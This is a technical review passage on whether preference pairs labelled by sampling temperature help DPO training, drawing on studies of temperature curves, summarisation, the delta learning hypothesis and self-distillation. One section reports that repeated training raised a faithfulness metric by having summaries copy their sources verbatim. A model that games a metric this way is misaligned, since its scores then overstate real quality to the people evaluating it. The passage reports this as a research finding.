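Average accuracy can stay flat across temperatures even when temperature has a large effect on individual questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured these effects in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, testing four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, and plotted each question's success rate against temperature.

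Nearly all the success-rate curves had one of two shapes: a steady fall from 100% as the temperature rises, or a rise from zero to a single peak followed by a fall. Every curve starts at either 100% or zero because greedy decoding (T = 0) gives the same answer every time.

Orly and colleagues studied how best to spread several attempts across temperatures, but their curves also have a consequence for preference pairs. Suppose the chosen answer comes from greedy decoding and the rejected one from high-temperature sampling. If greedy decoding gets a question right, every pair with one correct and one incorrect answer is labelled correctly. If it gets the question wrong, every such pair is labelled incorrectly, because only the high-temperature answer can be correct. The label is therefore always wrong on the questions where the model has the most to gain, which are those it can solve by sampling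 but not by greedy decoding.

A low but positive temperature helps with some of these questions. On many of the easier ones that greedy decoding gets wrong, the success rate peaks at a temperature very close to zero, so a little randomness is enough to move the model off its wrong answer. For any single question, the label is right more often than wrong if the success rate is higher at the lower temperature, and wrong more often than right if both temperatures lie below the peak. The peak temperature varies between questions, and its average changes with their difficulty, so no pair of temperatures will suit a mixed set of prompts.

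### Close and distant temperatures

A developer could try to make the label more accurate by moving the temperatures further apart. La Rosa tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and three of them at up to 2.0. One of the tests was MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions. The last column of the table converts some of the results into label accuracy, again assuming the two answers are independent. Real answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the true values are probably further from 50%.

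| Model | Temperatures | Accuracy at lower | Accuracy at higher | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 and 1.3 | 64.0% | 64.7% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.7 and 1.3 | 63.3% | 60.0% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 and 1.3 | 65.3% | 58.0% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 48.0% | 38.0% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 and 1.3 | 48.0% | 10.0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7 and 2.0 | 65.3% | 0.0% | 100% |

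Each accuracy comes from 50 business questions with three answers per question, so the first three rows are consistent with no difference, but the last two show a large, real drop. Six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10.

The collapse comes from answers that hit the length limit or never state a choice, not from worse reasoning. In all six models, the share of answers that were complete but wrong stayed flat or fell. At T = 1.3, 86% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers hit the limit. One of them began with a sensible plan for valuing a company's inventory and ended in a string of unrelated words. La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, classify a sample of answers without giving it the temperature. Of the sampled Llama answers that hit the limit, it classified all eight from T = 1.3 as degenerate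 and all eight from T = 0.7 as coherent but unfinished.

Llama-3.1-8B gave few complete answers at temperature 1.3, but 78.9% of them were correct, the same share as for greedy answers to the same questions. This comparison rests on only 19 answers, and other models did worse. Hermes-3-8B's complete answers at 1.3 were correct 47.7% of the time, against 64.0% for greedy decoding, so a high temperature can also make complete answers less accurate. But for Llama, nearly all of the 89% label accuracy comes from pairs in which one answer is readable and the other is not.

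Pairs whose rejected answer is a string of unrelated words are easy to label correctly, but the model learns very little from them because it already rarely produces such strings at normal temperatures. Training on these pairs can also harm the model through the squeezing effect, because the rejected answers are full of very unlikely tokens.

Truncation can leave little difference in accuracy between the two sides of a pair. One method, top-nσ, keeps only the tokens whose raw scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. La Rosa ran Llama-3.1-8B at four levels of numerical precision and averaged the results. Without truncation, accuracy fell from 47.8% at T = 0.7 to 7.0% at T = 1.3. With top-nσ, it was 48.8% at T = 1.3. Pairing the untruncated answers at T = 0.7 with the truncated ones at T = 1.3 would give a label accuracy of about 49%.

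Close temperatures, or distant ones with effective truncation, therefore produce two plausible answers and a label that is close to random. Without truncation, distant temperatures produce accurate labels, but on pairs where the better answer is already obvious. The result is somewhere in between for a model that gets gradually worse without breaking down, as ministral-3 did on the engineering problems, where its scores at temperatures 0 and 1 correspond to a label accuracy of about 62%.

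The collapse is easy to detect without an answer key. In La Rosa's tests, the models that broke down showed sharp changes in how many answers hit the length limit or failed to state an answer in the requested form. A developer can count both before training. If the counts jump between the two temperatures, the label mostly separates intact text from broken text. If they stay level, the label may be unrelated to quality, and the developer can only find out by checking the answers' content.

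### Why the likeliest answer can be worse

In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often unlike anything a good writer would produce. Suppose a good writer uses the most predictable next word 60% of the time. The most probable 100-word passage uses the most predictable word every time, but the writer would produce that passage only about once in 10²² attempts. A typical passage would contain about 40 less predictable words. Always choosing the most predictable word therefore removes the variation that makes the writing good.

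Researchers use the term "probability-quality paradox" for the mismatch between the probability a model assigns to a text and how good readers find it. The loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2 are an extreme case. More recent models repeat themselves far less, but they still do it. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.0-8B continue passages from Wikipedia and measured how often sequences of three items recurred. The rate was 0.36% under greedy decoding and 0.22% after they trained an add-on to choose the temperature for each token.

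Factual questions pose a different problem because a model can be confidently wrong. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked two OpenAI models 1,500 yes-or-no questions, including whether certain numbers are prime. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about such false claims separately, it identified 87% of them as wrong.

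Changing the temperature had little effect on these errors. GPT-4 got 83.4% of the questions wrong with greedy decoding and 82% to 83% wrong at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. The older ChatGPT model got 60.1% wrong with greedy decoding and 58% to 59% wrong at the higher temperatures. Asking the models to think step by step made a far larger difference, cutting GPT-4's error rate to 3.9%. These models are now old, and current ones often reason before they answer, but the experiment still shows that a model can make the same mistake at both low and high temperatures. Labelling a pair by temperature would then mean preferring one false explanation of why a prime number is not prime over another.

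When the model is confidently wrong and a pair does contain exactly one correct answer, the label is almost certain to be wrong. In the tablet leaflet example, suppose the model gives "water" a probability of 0.95 and "food", the correct word, only 0.05. It then samples "food" 0.3% of the time at T = 0.5 and 19% of the time at T = 2. About 19% of pairs contain exactly one correct answer, and the label is right in only 1.2% of those, because the correct answer nearly always comes from the higher temperature. If "water" were the correct word, the label would be right in 98.8% of the pairs that differ. The probabilities and temperatures are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case applies.

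### The best temperature depends on the task

Dhuliawala and colleagues used preference pairs to find out which temperature suits each prompt, rather than assuming that a low one is better. They froze Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct and attached a small network that uses the model's internal state to select one of six temperatures between 0 and 1.

To train the network, they sampled 16 answers per prompt at various temperatures. An answer key for mathematics and a reward model for other tasks then picked out a good answer and a bad one. Their method, latent preference optimisation, applies a version of the DPO loss to the temperatures that produced those two answers:

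loss = −log σ( β · log P(t_C) − β · log P(t_R) )

Here t_C and t_R are the temperatures used to sample the chosen and rejected answers, and P is the probability that the network gives to each temperature. The loss has no reference model because the original model had no network for choosing temperatures. The temperature label reverses this procedure by assuming which temperature is better and using that to decide which answer is better.

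The network learned to choose low temperatures for grade-school mathematics, high ones for short stories and a mixture for general instructions. The table shows how three fixed temperatures performed. For stories and general instructions, the figures are win rates against the network's choices, based on the reward model's scores.

| Fixed temperature | Mathematics: accuracy | Stories: win rate | General instructions: win rate |
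|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |
| 0.6 | 79.2% | 43.4% | 47.9% |
| 1.0 | 78.3% | 47.9% | 45.1% |

On the mathematics problems, a label that prefers greedy answers to those sampled at T = 1 would be right in about 55% of the pairs where only one answer is correct, if the answers are independent. For stories, it would probably be wrong more often than right. The general instructions show no clear trend, and the best fixed temperature for them was 0.4, with a win rate of 49.2%. These results all come from one 2024 model, and the reward model's scores for stories may not match readers' preferences. Even so, a developer who applied this label to all three kinds of prompt would probably make the model's stories worse while improving its mathematics only slightly.

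High temperatures also supplied more of the chosen training answers than low ones did on every task. This does not mean that high-temperature answers are better on average, because they presumably vary more in quality and so are more likely to include both the best and the worst of the 16. A judge can pick out the good ones, but labelling by temperature would reject them all.

The best temperature can even change within one answer. In another experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues asked for stories in which every sentence begins with a word starting with "Ab". A version of the network that set a temperature for every token averaged 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest. Against stories written entirely at T = 1, its stories won 87.8% of comparisons on following the rule but only 31.5% on quality, partly because a story that ignores the rule is easier to write well. A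 single label for the whole answer cannot indicate that only the opening words of each sentence need to be predictable.

### Large probability gaps

A developer could also use the model's probabilities to select pairs, and leave the labelling to someone else. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, kept only the pairs in which the reference model gave the two answers clearly different probabilities:

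| log q(C)/length of C − log q(R)/length of R | ≥ δ

As before, q is the frozen model's probability for a whole answer. Dividing its logarithm by the answer's length gives the average log-probability per token, so answers don't count as improbable just for being long. With δ = 1, the tokens of one answer must be, on average, at least 2.7 times as likely as those of the other.

They applied this filter to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had already scored the answers. Pairs with larger probability gaps tended to have larger gaps in GPT-4's scores. Training on the selected pairs gave slightly better results than training on all pairs. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, one Llama model scored 7.80 after DPO on 31% of the data and 7.40 after DPO on the full set. Mistral 7B did best with 70% of the data, scoring 7.13 against 6.96 with the full set, and stricter filters brought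 almost no gain.

This isn't evidence that a model's probabilities reveal which answer is better, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference. The filter therefore keeps a pair with a large gap even if the model assigns the worse answer a higher probability. Diwan and colleagues say explicitly that the reference model can identify a clear pair without identifying which answer is better; that information came from GPT-4's scores.

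The filter would also behave differently on temperature pairs. UltraFeedback's answers come from several models, whereas the answers in a temperature pair differ in probability because the developer sampled them at different temperatures. The pairs with the widest probability gaps would often be those whose high-temperature answer was nonsense. Selecting for a large gap would then favour the least useful pairs for training, and the confident errors among the pairs it kept would still be mislabelled.

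## Training experiments with pairs made by decoding method

Choi and colleagues trained three models on two datasets to prefer their own beam-search summaries over their own random samples. The training made the models' summaries somewhat more faithful to the source texts. The evidence that readers would also prefer these summaries is much weaker. Only one small part of the experiment came close to pairing low- and high-temperature answers.

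### How the summarisation experiment worked

Choi and colleagues call their method model-based preference optimisation (MPO). They tested it on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, and XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The models were GPT-J, Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B, which date from 2021 to 2023 and have six or seven billion parameters.

Each model was first trained to summarise using the summaries supplied with the datasets. It then generated two summaries of each text in a separate part of the data, about 6,450 posts or 11,300 articles. The chosen summary came from beam search, keeping six partial summaries at a time, and the rejected one came from sampling at T = 5 for GPT-J or T = 1 for the other two models. DPO training then made one pass over the pairs with β = 0.5.

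The main measure was AlignScore, which uses a model to check whether the source text supports the summary. The table shows scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with beam search before the slash and greedy decoding after it. The middle column shows scores for the model trained only to imitate the chosen summaries.

| Dataset and model | Before | Fine-tuned on chosen summaries | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
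| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.21 / 83.54 | 89.90 / 82.04 | 91.61 / 86.82 |
| TL;DR, Mistral | 87.85 / 82.74 | 83.96 / 79.70 | 92.12 / 89.39 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA2 | 84.92 / 77.68 | 81.10 / 79.58 | 85.33 / 78.03 |
| XSUM, GPT-J | 64.01 / 52.66 | 66.42 / 40.71 | 65.26 / 54.39 |
| XSUM, Mistral | 66.31 / 60.00 | 63.74 / 61.14 | 68.58 / 64.57 |
| XSUM, LLaMA2 | 65.80 / 57.57 | 46.96 / 39.86 | 67.31 / 60.48 |

DPO raised the score in all six cases with both decoding methods, but the gains varied a lot. With beam search, Mistral gained 4.3 points on TL;DR and LLaMA2 only 0.4. For LLaMA2 on TL;DR, more training on the datasets' own summaries worked better than DPO, bringing the score to 87.93. Choi and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so a gain as small as LLaMA2's could easily be due to chance.

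Switching the original model from greedy decoding to beam search, which requires no training, raised the score more than DPO did in five of the six cases in the table. The exception was Mistral on TL;DR, where greedy decoding after DPO scored 89.39 and beam search with the original model scored 87.85. Training still has a practical advantage because greedy decoding is much faster. GPT-J took about 20 hours to write its test summaries with beam search and five and a half hours with greedy decoding. In all six cases, using beam search after DPO scored higher than either method alone.

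GPT-J's average beam-search scores on TL;DR before and after DPO may cover different posts. Choi and colleagues report that the "response ratio", apparently the share of posts for which the model produced a summary at all, rose from 81.2% before DPO to 99.9% afterwards. With greedy decoding the ratio was above 99% both times, so the rise in the greedy-decoding score from 83.54 to 86.82 is the safer comparison.

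### What other judges preferred

A faithful summary can still be poor, for example if it leaves out the main point, so Choi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare summaries from TL;DR. The MPO model won 59.4% of comparisons against the original when both used beam search, but only 51.3% when both used greedy decoding. With about 6,000 comparisons, the margin of error is 1.3 points, so the greedy result barely differs from a tie.

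They also compared MPO with DPO on human preferences. MPO had the higher AlignScore (91.61 against 88.12), but GPT-3.5 rated it better in only 50.3% of comparisons with greedy decoding and 47.3% with beam search. The human preference data contained more pairs, often several per post, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label source. It does show that a higher AlignScore may not mean better overall quality.

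Ten students then judged 100 pairs of summaries from these two models and preferred MPO's in 51. This is little evidence of which model is better, because Choi and colleagues chose 50 posts on which MPO's summary had a much higher AlignScore and 50 on which the other model's scored higher. The students agreed with AlignScore in 69 of the 100 cases, so the score does track something people notice. When asked which summary was inconsistent with the post, they named only MPO's in 29 cases and only the other model's in 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

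### Changing the members of the pair

Choi and colleagues also trained GPT-J on TL;DR with other combinations. The last column gives ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the dataset's reference summary.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 89.21 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | T = 5 | 91.61 | 26.10 |
| Greedy | T = 5 | 90.57 | 26.87 |
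| T = 5 | Beam search | 87.59 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 51.96 | 0.87 |

Pairing greedy answers with samples at T = 5 is the closest the experiment comes to a temperature label. It gained 1.4 points in a single run, slightly more than half the gain from beam search. It is also an extreme case, because the rejected answers were close to random words. At T = 5, GPT-J's summaries had an AlignScore of 24.66 and shared only 0.5% of their two-word sequences with its greedy summaries.

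The ideal result derived earlier does not explain this gain. It would have moved all the probability onto the greedy summary for each post, so beam search would have found that summary too. GPT-J's greedy summaries scored only 83.54 before training, so the score should have fallen. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something more general than which summary was preferred for each post. Text sampled at T = 5 has almost nothing to do with its source, so training the model away from such text may have taught it to stay closer to the source. If so, the gain depends on having a source text, which a request for advice or a story usually lacks.

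After training on reversed labels, the model lost only 1.6 points and its summaries looked much the same, although the ideal result predicts that it would write nonsense. This is probably because DPO can fit a label about nonsense without changing what the model normally writes. Suppose a nonsense summary has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in a million. Doubling each probability makes the whole summary about 10¹⁵ times as likely. With β = 0.5, this produces a margin of 17 and a probability above 99.99999% for the reversed label. The loss is then almost zero, but each token still has a probability of only two in a million. Halving the probabilities would fit the normal label just as easily.

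Training can also fail when the two answers are similar. With GPT-J, beam search and greedy decoding produced summaries that shared about 35% of their two-word sequences. After training on these pairs, the model wrote summaries with almost no wording in common with the dataset's. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two answers, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO can make even the chosen answer less likely when the two are alike.

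The collapse suggests that using close temperatures is risky, but it comes from a single run. Choi and colleagues also did not train a model on randomly labelled pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain came from preferring the right answer rather than from DPO on these texts in general.

### Repeated training and copying

Several methods repeat DPO, using each trained model to generate the next set of pairs. Choi and colleagues tried three rounds. They generated the chosen summaries by beam search with the latest model, but always sampled the rejected ones from the original model, at a temperature of 5 in the first round, 3 in the second and 1 in the third.

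The summaries became more faithful with each round, but they also copied more of the source. One Reddit user wanted to become an anaesthetist and asked what the training was like. The original model wrote that the user wanted to become one and was unsure how. By the third round, the summary opened with the post's title, word for word, including its question about whether any doctors were "lurking".

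Copying is an easy way to raise a faithfulness score, since a source always supports its own sentences. Choi and colleagues trace the increase in copying to the original model's beam-search summaries, which already copied a little. Because the preferred summaries in each round contained copying, training strengthened it. AlignScore gives copied text high scores, so they found the problem only by separately measuring how much text the summaries took from their sources.

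### Later tests

Few later experiments appear to label pairs by decoding method alone. The most direct follow-up is by Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They object that beam search summaries are more faithful on average but not in every pair, so always preferring them mislabels some pairs, especially when the alternative is a similar greedy summary.

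In their measurements, the gap also varies with the model. The table compares the AlignScore of greedy and randomly sampled summaries from an older summariser (BART), GPT-J and two newer models.

| Model | XSUM: greedy | XSUM: sampled | TL;DR: greedy | TL;DR: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 58.9 | 19.2 | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| GPT-J | 50.5 | 17.4 | 83.6 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 83.6 | 67.3 | 90.7 | 83.7 |
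| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 80.5 | 60.2 | 87.9 | 75.6 |

On TL;DR, the gap shrinks from 38 points for BART to 7 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, so a label that prefers the greedy summary would be much less reliable for the newer model. The gap between beam search and greedy decoding is even smaller, with scores of 91.4 and 90.7 for LLaMA-3.2-3B on TL;DR.

Ye and colleagues also generated both summaries with the model being trained, but labelled them differently. They deliberately made the summaries similar, for instance by pairing the two best results of one beam search. They then scored each summary with two automatic factuality metrics and kept a pair only if both metrics gave the same summary the higher score. They report better factuality than with Choi and colleagues' rule and no catastrophic forgetting in any model. Similar pairs had ruined GPT-J when the beam search summary was always labelled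 as the better one, but they were useful when the labels depended on a check of the content. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that label accuracy matters most when the answers are similar.

Beam search may be a poor stand-in for quality. *From r to Q* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge summaries of 256 TL;DR posts by a GPT-J model that had been through reinforcement learning. Keeping two partial summaries during the search instead of one raised the win rate, but keeping five or seven lowered it and made the summaries much longer. Searching harder for likely text can therefore produce summaries that a judge likes less. Choi and colleagues kept six, but their model had a different training history and their main measure was faithfulness, so the two results do not contradict each other.

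According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, modern chat systems no longer use beam search and normally sample with a temperature. DeepSeek recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for one of its open models, because lower ones can cause endless repetition and higher ones can cause incoherence. A greedy answer from such a model might therefore repeat itself endlessly, even though the pair marks it as chosen.

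Experiments outside text summarisation also sample a model's own answers, but they usually use a separate model or program to compare them. In speech summarisation, *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to choose between two samples, while *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) ranks cleaned-up recordings with a program that predicts listeners' ratings. For translation, *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) uses a quality-scoring model.

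*Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) comes closer to labelling pairs by decoding method. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples many translations and prefers the one most similar, on average, to the others. But a separately trained metric, BLEURT, measures the similarity, so the labels still contain information from outside the model.

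*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), which studies models that describe images, observes that a pair made from a model's own answers cannot effectively correct an invented detail that appears in both. It uses GPT-4V to rewrite the answers instead. *DreamRealm* (2026) uses high-temperature sampling to find wrong answers about an image, then looks for those to which the model assigns high probability. Labelling pairs by temperature is most likely to mark these errors as chosen.

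### Does quality matter more, or the difference?

Temperature pairs never contain an answer better than the model can already write. Whether DPO can still learn from them depends partly on what a pair must contain, and researchers disagree about that. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a consistent difference in quality can be enough, even if both answers are worse than what the model normally writes.

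Pan and colleagues also used a reward model's scores to vary separately the quality of the chosen answers and the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. With the gap held at about 3.5 reward points, better chosen answers raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 33.0. With the chosen answers held fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the score only from 31.6 to 33.0. Better chosen answers helped much less on grade-school mathematics, raising accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2%, so the finding applies most clearly to general conversation.

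They also considered keeping the chosen answers fixed but drawing new rejected ones from the model as it trains. They proved that, for small β, each DPO update is then roughly the same as an update that imitates the chosen answers, plus a pull towards the reference model. The two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts. If the rejected answer in a temperature pair is a fresh sample at T = 1, DPO would therefore do little more than fine-tune the model on the low-temperature answers.

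Geng and colleagues first tested how DPO changes the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9. They trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, so even the chosen answers had fewer than usual. The trained model produced 81.1 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into one. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the number to 4.4, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. From the three-versus-two pairs, the model had learned the direction of the difference and gone far past both examples. A temperature pair also has a consistent direction, towards likelier wording, and doesn't specify how far the model should move.

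Another experiment by Geng and colleagues resembles the temperature recipe more closely. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's greedy answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and greedy answers from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the rejected ones, without checking which were better. DPO raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning on the model's own answers alone lowered it to 62.7. A model can improve when the chosen answer is its own greedy output, but the gain was small, and the score on one benchmark of hard reasoning tasks fell from 72.7 to 71.4.

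The gain was larger with a weaker starting model. Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter model that Pan and colleagues also used and trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's standard preference data, which draw on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

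The two positions are closer than their main claims suggest. Geng and colleagues found that a larger gap helps only up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and Pan and colleagues agree that the answers need some contrast before quality becomes the main factor. Even the smaller gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may have been large enough. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen answers from a much weaker model limited the gain. But they saw little benefit from raising the chosen answers above the trained model's own level, and on this point the two groups still disagree.

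Choi and colleagues' results suggest that both the difference between the paired summaries and the quality of the chosen ones matter. Under beam search, training the model to imitate the chosen summaries made it less faithful in four of the six cases, while DPO on the pairs made it more faithful in all six, so the model learned something from the difference that it did not learn from the chosen summaries alone. Better chosen summaries also helped. When BART was trained on XSUM with chosen summaries from a decoding method designed for faithfulness, AlignScore reached 68.85, compared with 66.42 when they came from beam search.

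### Why a difference in temperature may not be enough

The smaller Llama model gave worse answers because it knew less. In a temperature pair, both answers come from the same knowledge, and Geng and colleagues' own theory shows why this matters. They studied a simple classifier that labels each input according to which side of a boundary it falls on. A vector of weights sets the boundary, and accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the correct one. Let α be the cosine of that angle, so that a higher α means a more accurate model. The model being trained has α_0, and the two "teachers" that supply the chosen and rejected labels have α_C and α_R. Training improves the model if

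κ = (α_C − α_R) · (1 − α_0²) − α_0 · s > 0

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers. In the second, s measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the trained model's existing errors. If the teachers are unrelated to that model and there are many weights, s is usually close to zero. For example, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a model that is 80% accurate, provided there are more than 2,000 weights.

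Geng and colleagues do not apply this to temperature, but their setup allows both teachers to be the model itself, sampled at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes a teacher's labels noisier without favouring any new direction, so the average update points exactly along the model's own vector. The useful signal and the error term cancel, and κ is zero. Training makes the vector longer, which makes the classifier more confident, but the angle and the accuracy stay the same.

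A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, and what it learns on one prompt can change its answers to others, as GPT-J's gain suggests. Still, the calculation shows that a gap in average quality between the two answers is not enough to improve the model. The chosen answer also has to avoid some of the trained model's mistakes, and a low-temperature answer tends to repeat them.

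Real models can also get worse when the preferred answers really are better than the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues found that a model performed worse after being trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from Qwen models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. Both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely during training. Because both were much better than the trained model's own answers, it may have been unlearning good behaviour.

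If a smaller model from the same family is available, it is probably a better source of rejected answers than a higher temperature. Geng and colleagues' rule of always preferring the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the pairs in their best dataset, and the smaller model costs less to run. Temperature labels were right for an estimated 55% to 70% of pairs on Apple's programming problems, counting only pairs in which one answer was correct. These figures measure different things, but training on pairs labelled by model size has also improved a general-purpose assistant's average across a broad set of benchmarks, which temperature labels have not been shown to do.

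## Fine-tuning on temperature-shifted samples without pairs

A developer can also train a model on its own samples without pairing them. Zhang and colleagues at Apple did this with unchecked samples, mostly drawn at high temperatures, and all six of their models got better at programming. High-temperature samples can therefore be useful training data, even though labelling pairs by temperature would always mark them as rejected.

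### Simple self-distillation

In simple self-distillation, Zhang and colleagues sampled one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned the model to imitate those solutions. They never ran the programs, and they removed only empty answers and one-line stubs.

The table shows results on LiveCodeBench v6. Pass@5 is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of five attempts.

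| Model | Temperature of training samples | pass@1 before and after | pass@5 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% |
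| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% |

The smaller gains are uncertain because the benchmark has only 131 problems, so a gain of 2.1 points is fewer than three problems. All six models also improved on an earlier set of 374 problems, by 0.8 to 11.4 points.

Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved most on hard problems, by 15.3 points compared with 6.5 on easy ones. For all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1. Extra attempts would help little if a model mostly repeated one solution, so these models must have still produced a variety of solutions after training. Choosing a better temperature could not have produced the same result, since the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct never scored above 43.5% in the sweep described earlier.

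### Locks and forks

Training a model on its own samples at T = 1, without truncation, should teach it nothing on average, because each token appears in the samples about as often as the model already predicts. Sampling at a different temperature or from a truncated distribution changes those frequencies, which gives the model something to learn.

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the particular value needed after "if n ==". At a "fork", several tokens are right. For example, a function can begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, each leading to a different solution.

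No single temperature suits both locks and forks. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model take its most likely approach at nearly every fork, even on problems where that approach fails. A high temperature lets the model try other approaches but also makes errors more likely at locks, where one wrong token can break the program.

Truncation can resolve this conflict. Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 0.97, and three workable tokens at a fork have probabilities of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.20. In both places, 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.03. The last row of the table uses Zhang and colleagues' sampling settings for the two Qwen Instruct models.

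| Sampling settings | Lock: right token | Fork: workable tokens | Fork: unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.97 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.03 |
| T = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.00 |
| T = 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.22, 0.15, 0.12 | 0.51 |
| T = 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.00 |

Truncation removes the unsuitable tokens at both the lock and the fork, while the high temperature makes the workable tokens at the fork closer to equally likely. Fine-tuning on such samples moves the model's own probabilities towards those in the last row. The developer can then sample from the trained model at a fairly high temperature with less risk of getting an unsuitable token at a lock.

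The training loss at a single position has the same structure. If T is the temperature of the training samples, it equals

loss = −log K + (1 − T) · H + T · D + constant

K is the total probability that the trained model gives to the tokens that survived truncation. H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over those tokens. D measures how far the model's preferences among them have moved from the original model's. The first term pushes probability out of the discarded tail. The factor (1 − T) is negative when T is above 1, so a more even spread lowers the loss, but it raises the loss when T is below 1. At a lock where only one token survives, the spread can't change, so only the first term matters.

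Zhang and colleagues also built a small simulation in which a run succeeds only if it makes the right choice at a starting point, one fork and three locks. At its best temperature, 0.64, the original model succeeded 8.3% of the time. After training, the best temperature was 2.09 and the success rate was 13.8%. The training samples came from T = 0.9 with top-p truncation at 0.85. Truncation must account for the gain, because comparing the models at their best evaluation temperatures cancels out any effect of the training temperature alone.

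### How training and evaluation temperatures combine

If a model perfectly learns untruncated samples drawn at temperature T_train, sampling from it at T_eval is equivalent to sampling from the original model at T_train × T_eval. The first temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T_train, and the second raises the result to the power 1/T_eval. For example, a model trained on samples at T = 1.5 and evaluated at 0.8 should behave like the original at 1.2.

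Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-Instruct with five training temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 and evaluation temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. A curve based only on the product of the two temperatures accounted for about 75% of the variation in pass@1 and peaked at a product near 1.2. Using truncation when sampling the training data raised the highest pass@1. The best run with truncation used a training temperature of 2.0, an evaluation temperature of 1.1 and the top ten tokens, and reached 49.7%. This is below the main result of 55.3%, partly because these runs were shorter.

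DPO on temperature pairs moves a model far from that peak. With temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9 and β = 0.5, the exponent derived earlier implies that the ideal trained model behaves like the original at a temperature of about 0.18. The evaluation temperature would have to be about 6.5 to bring the product back to 1.2.

### Training on near-gibberish

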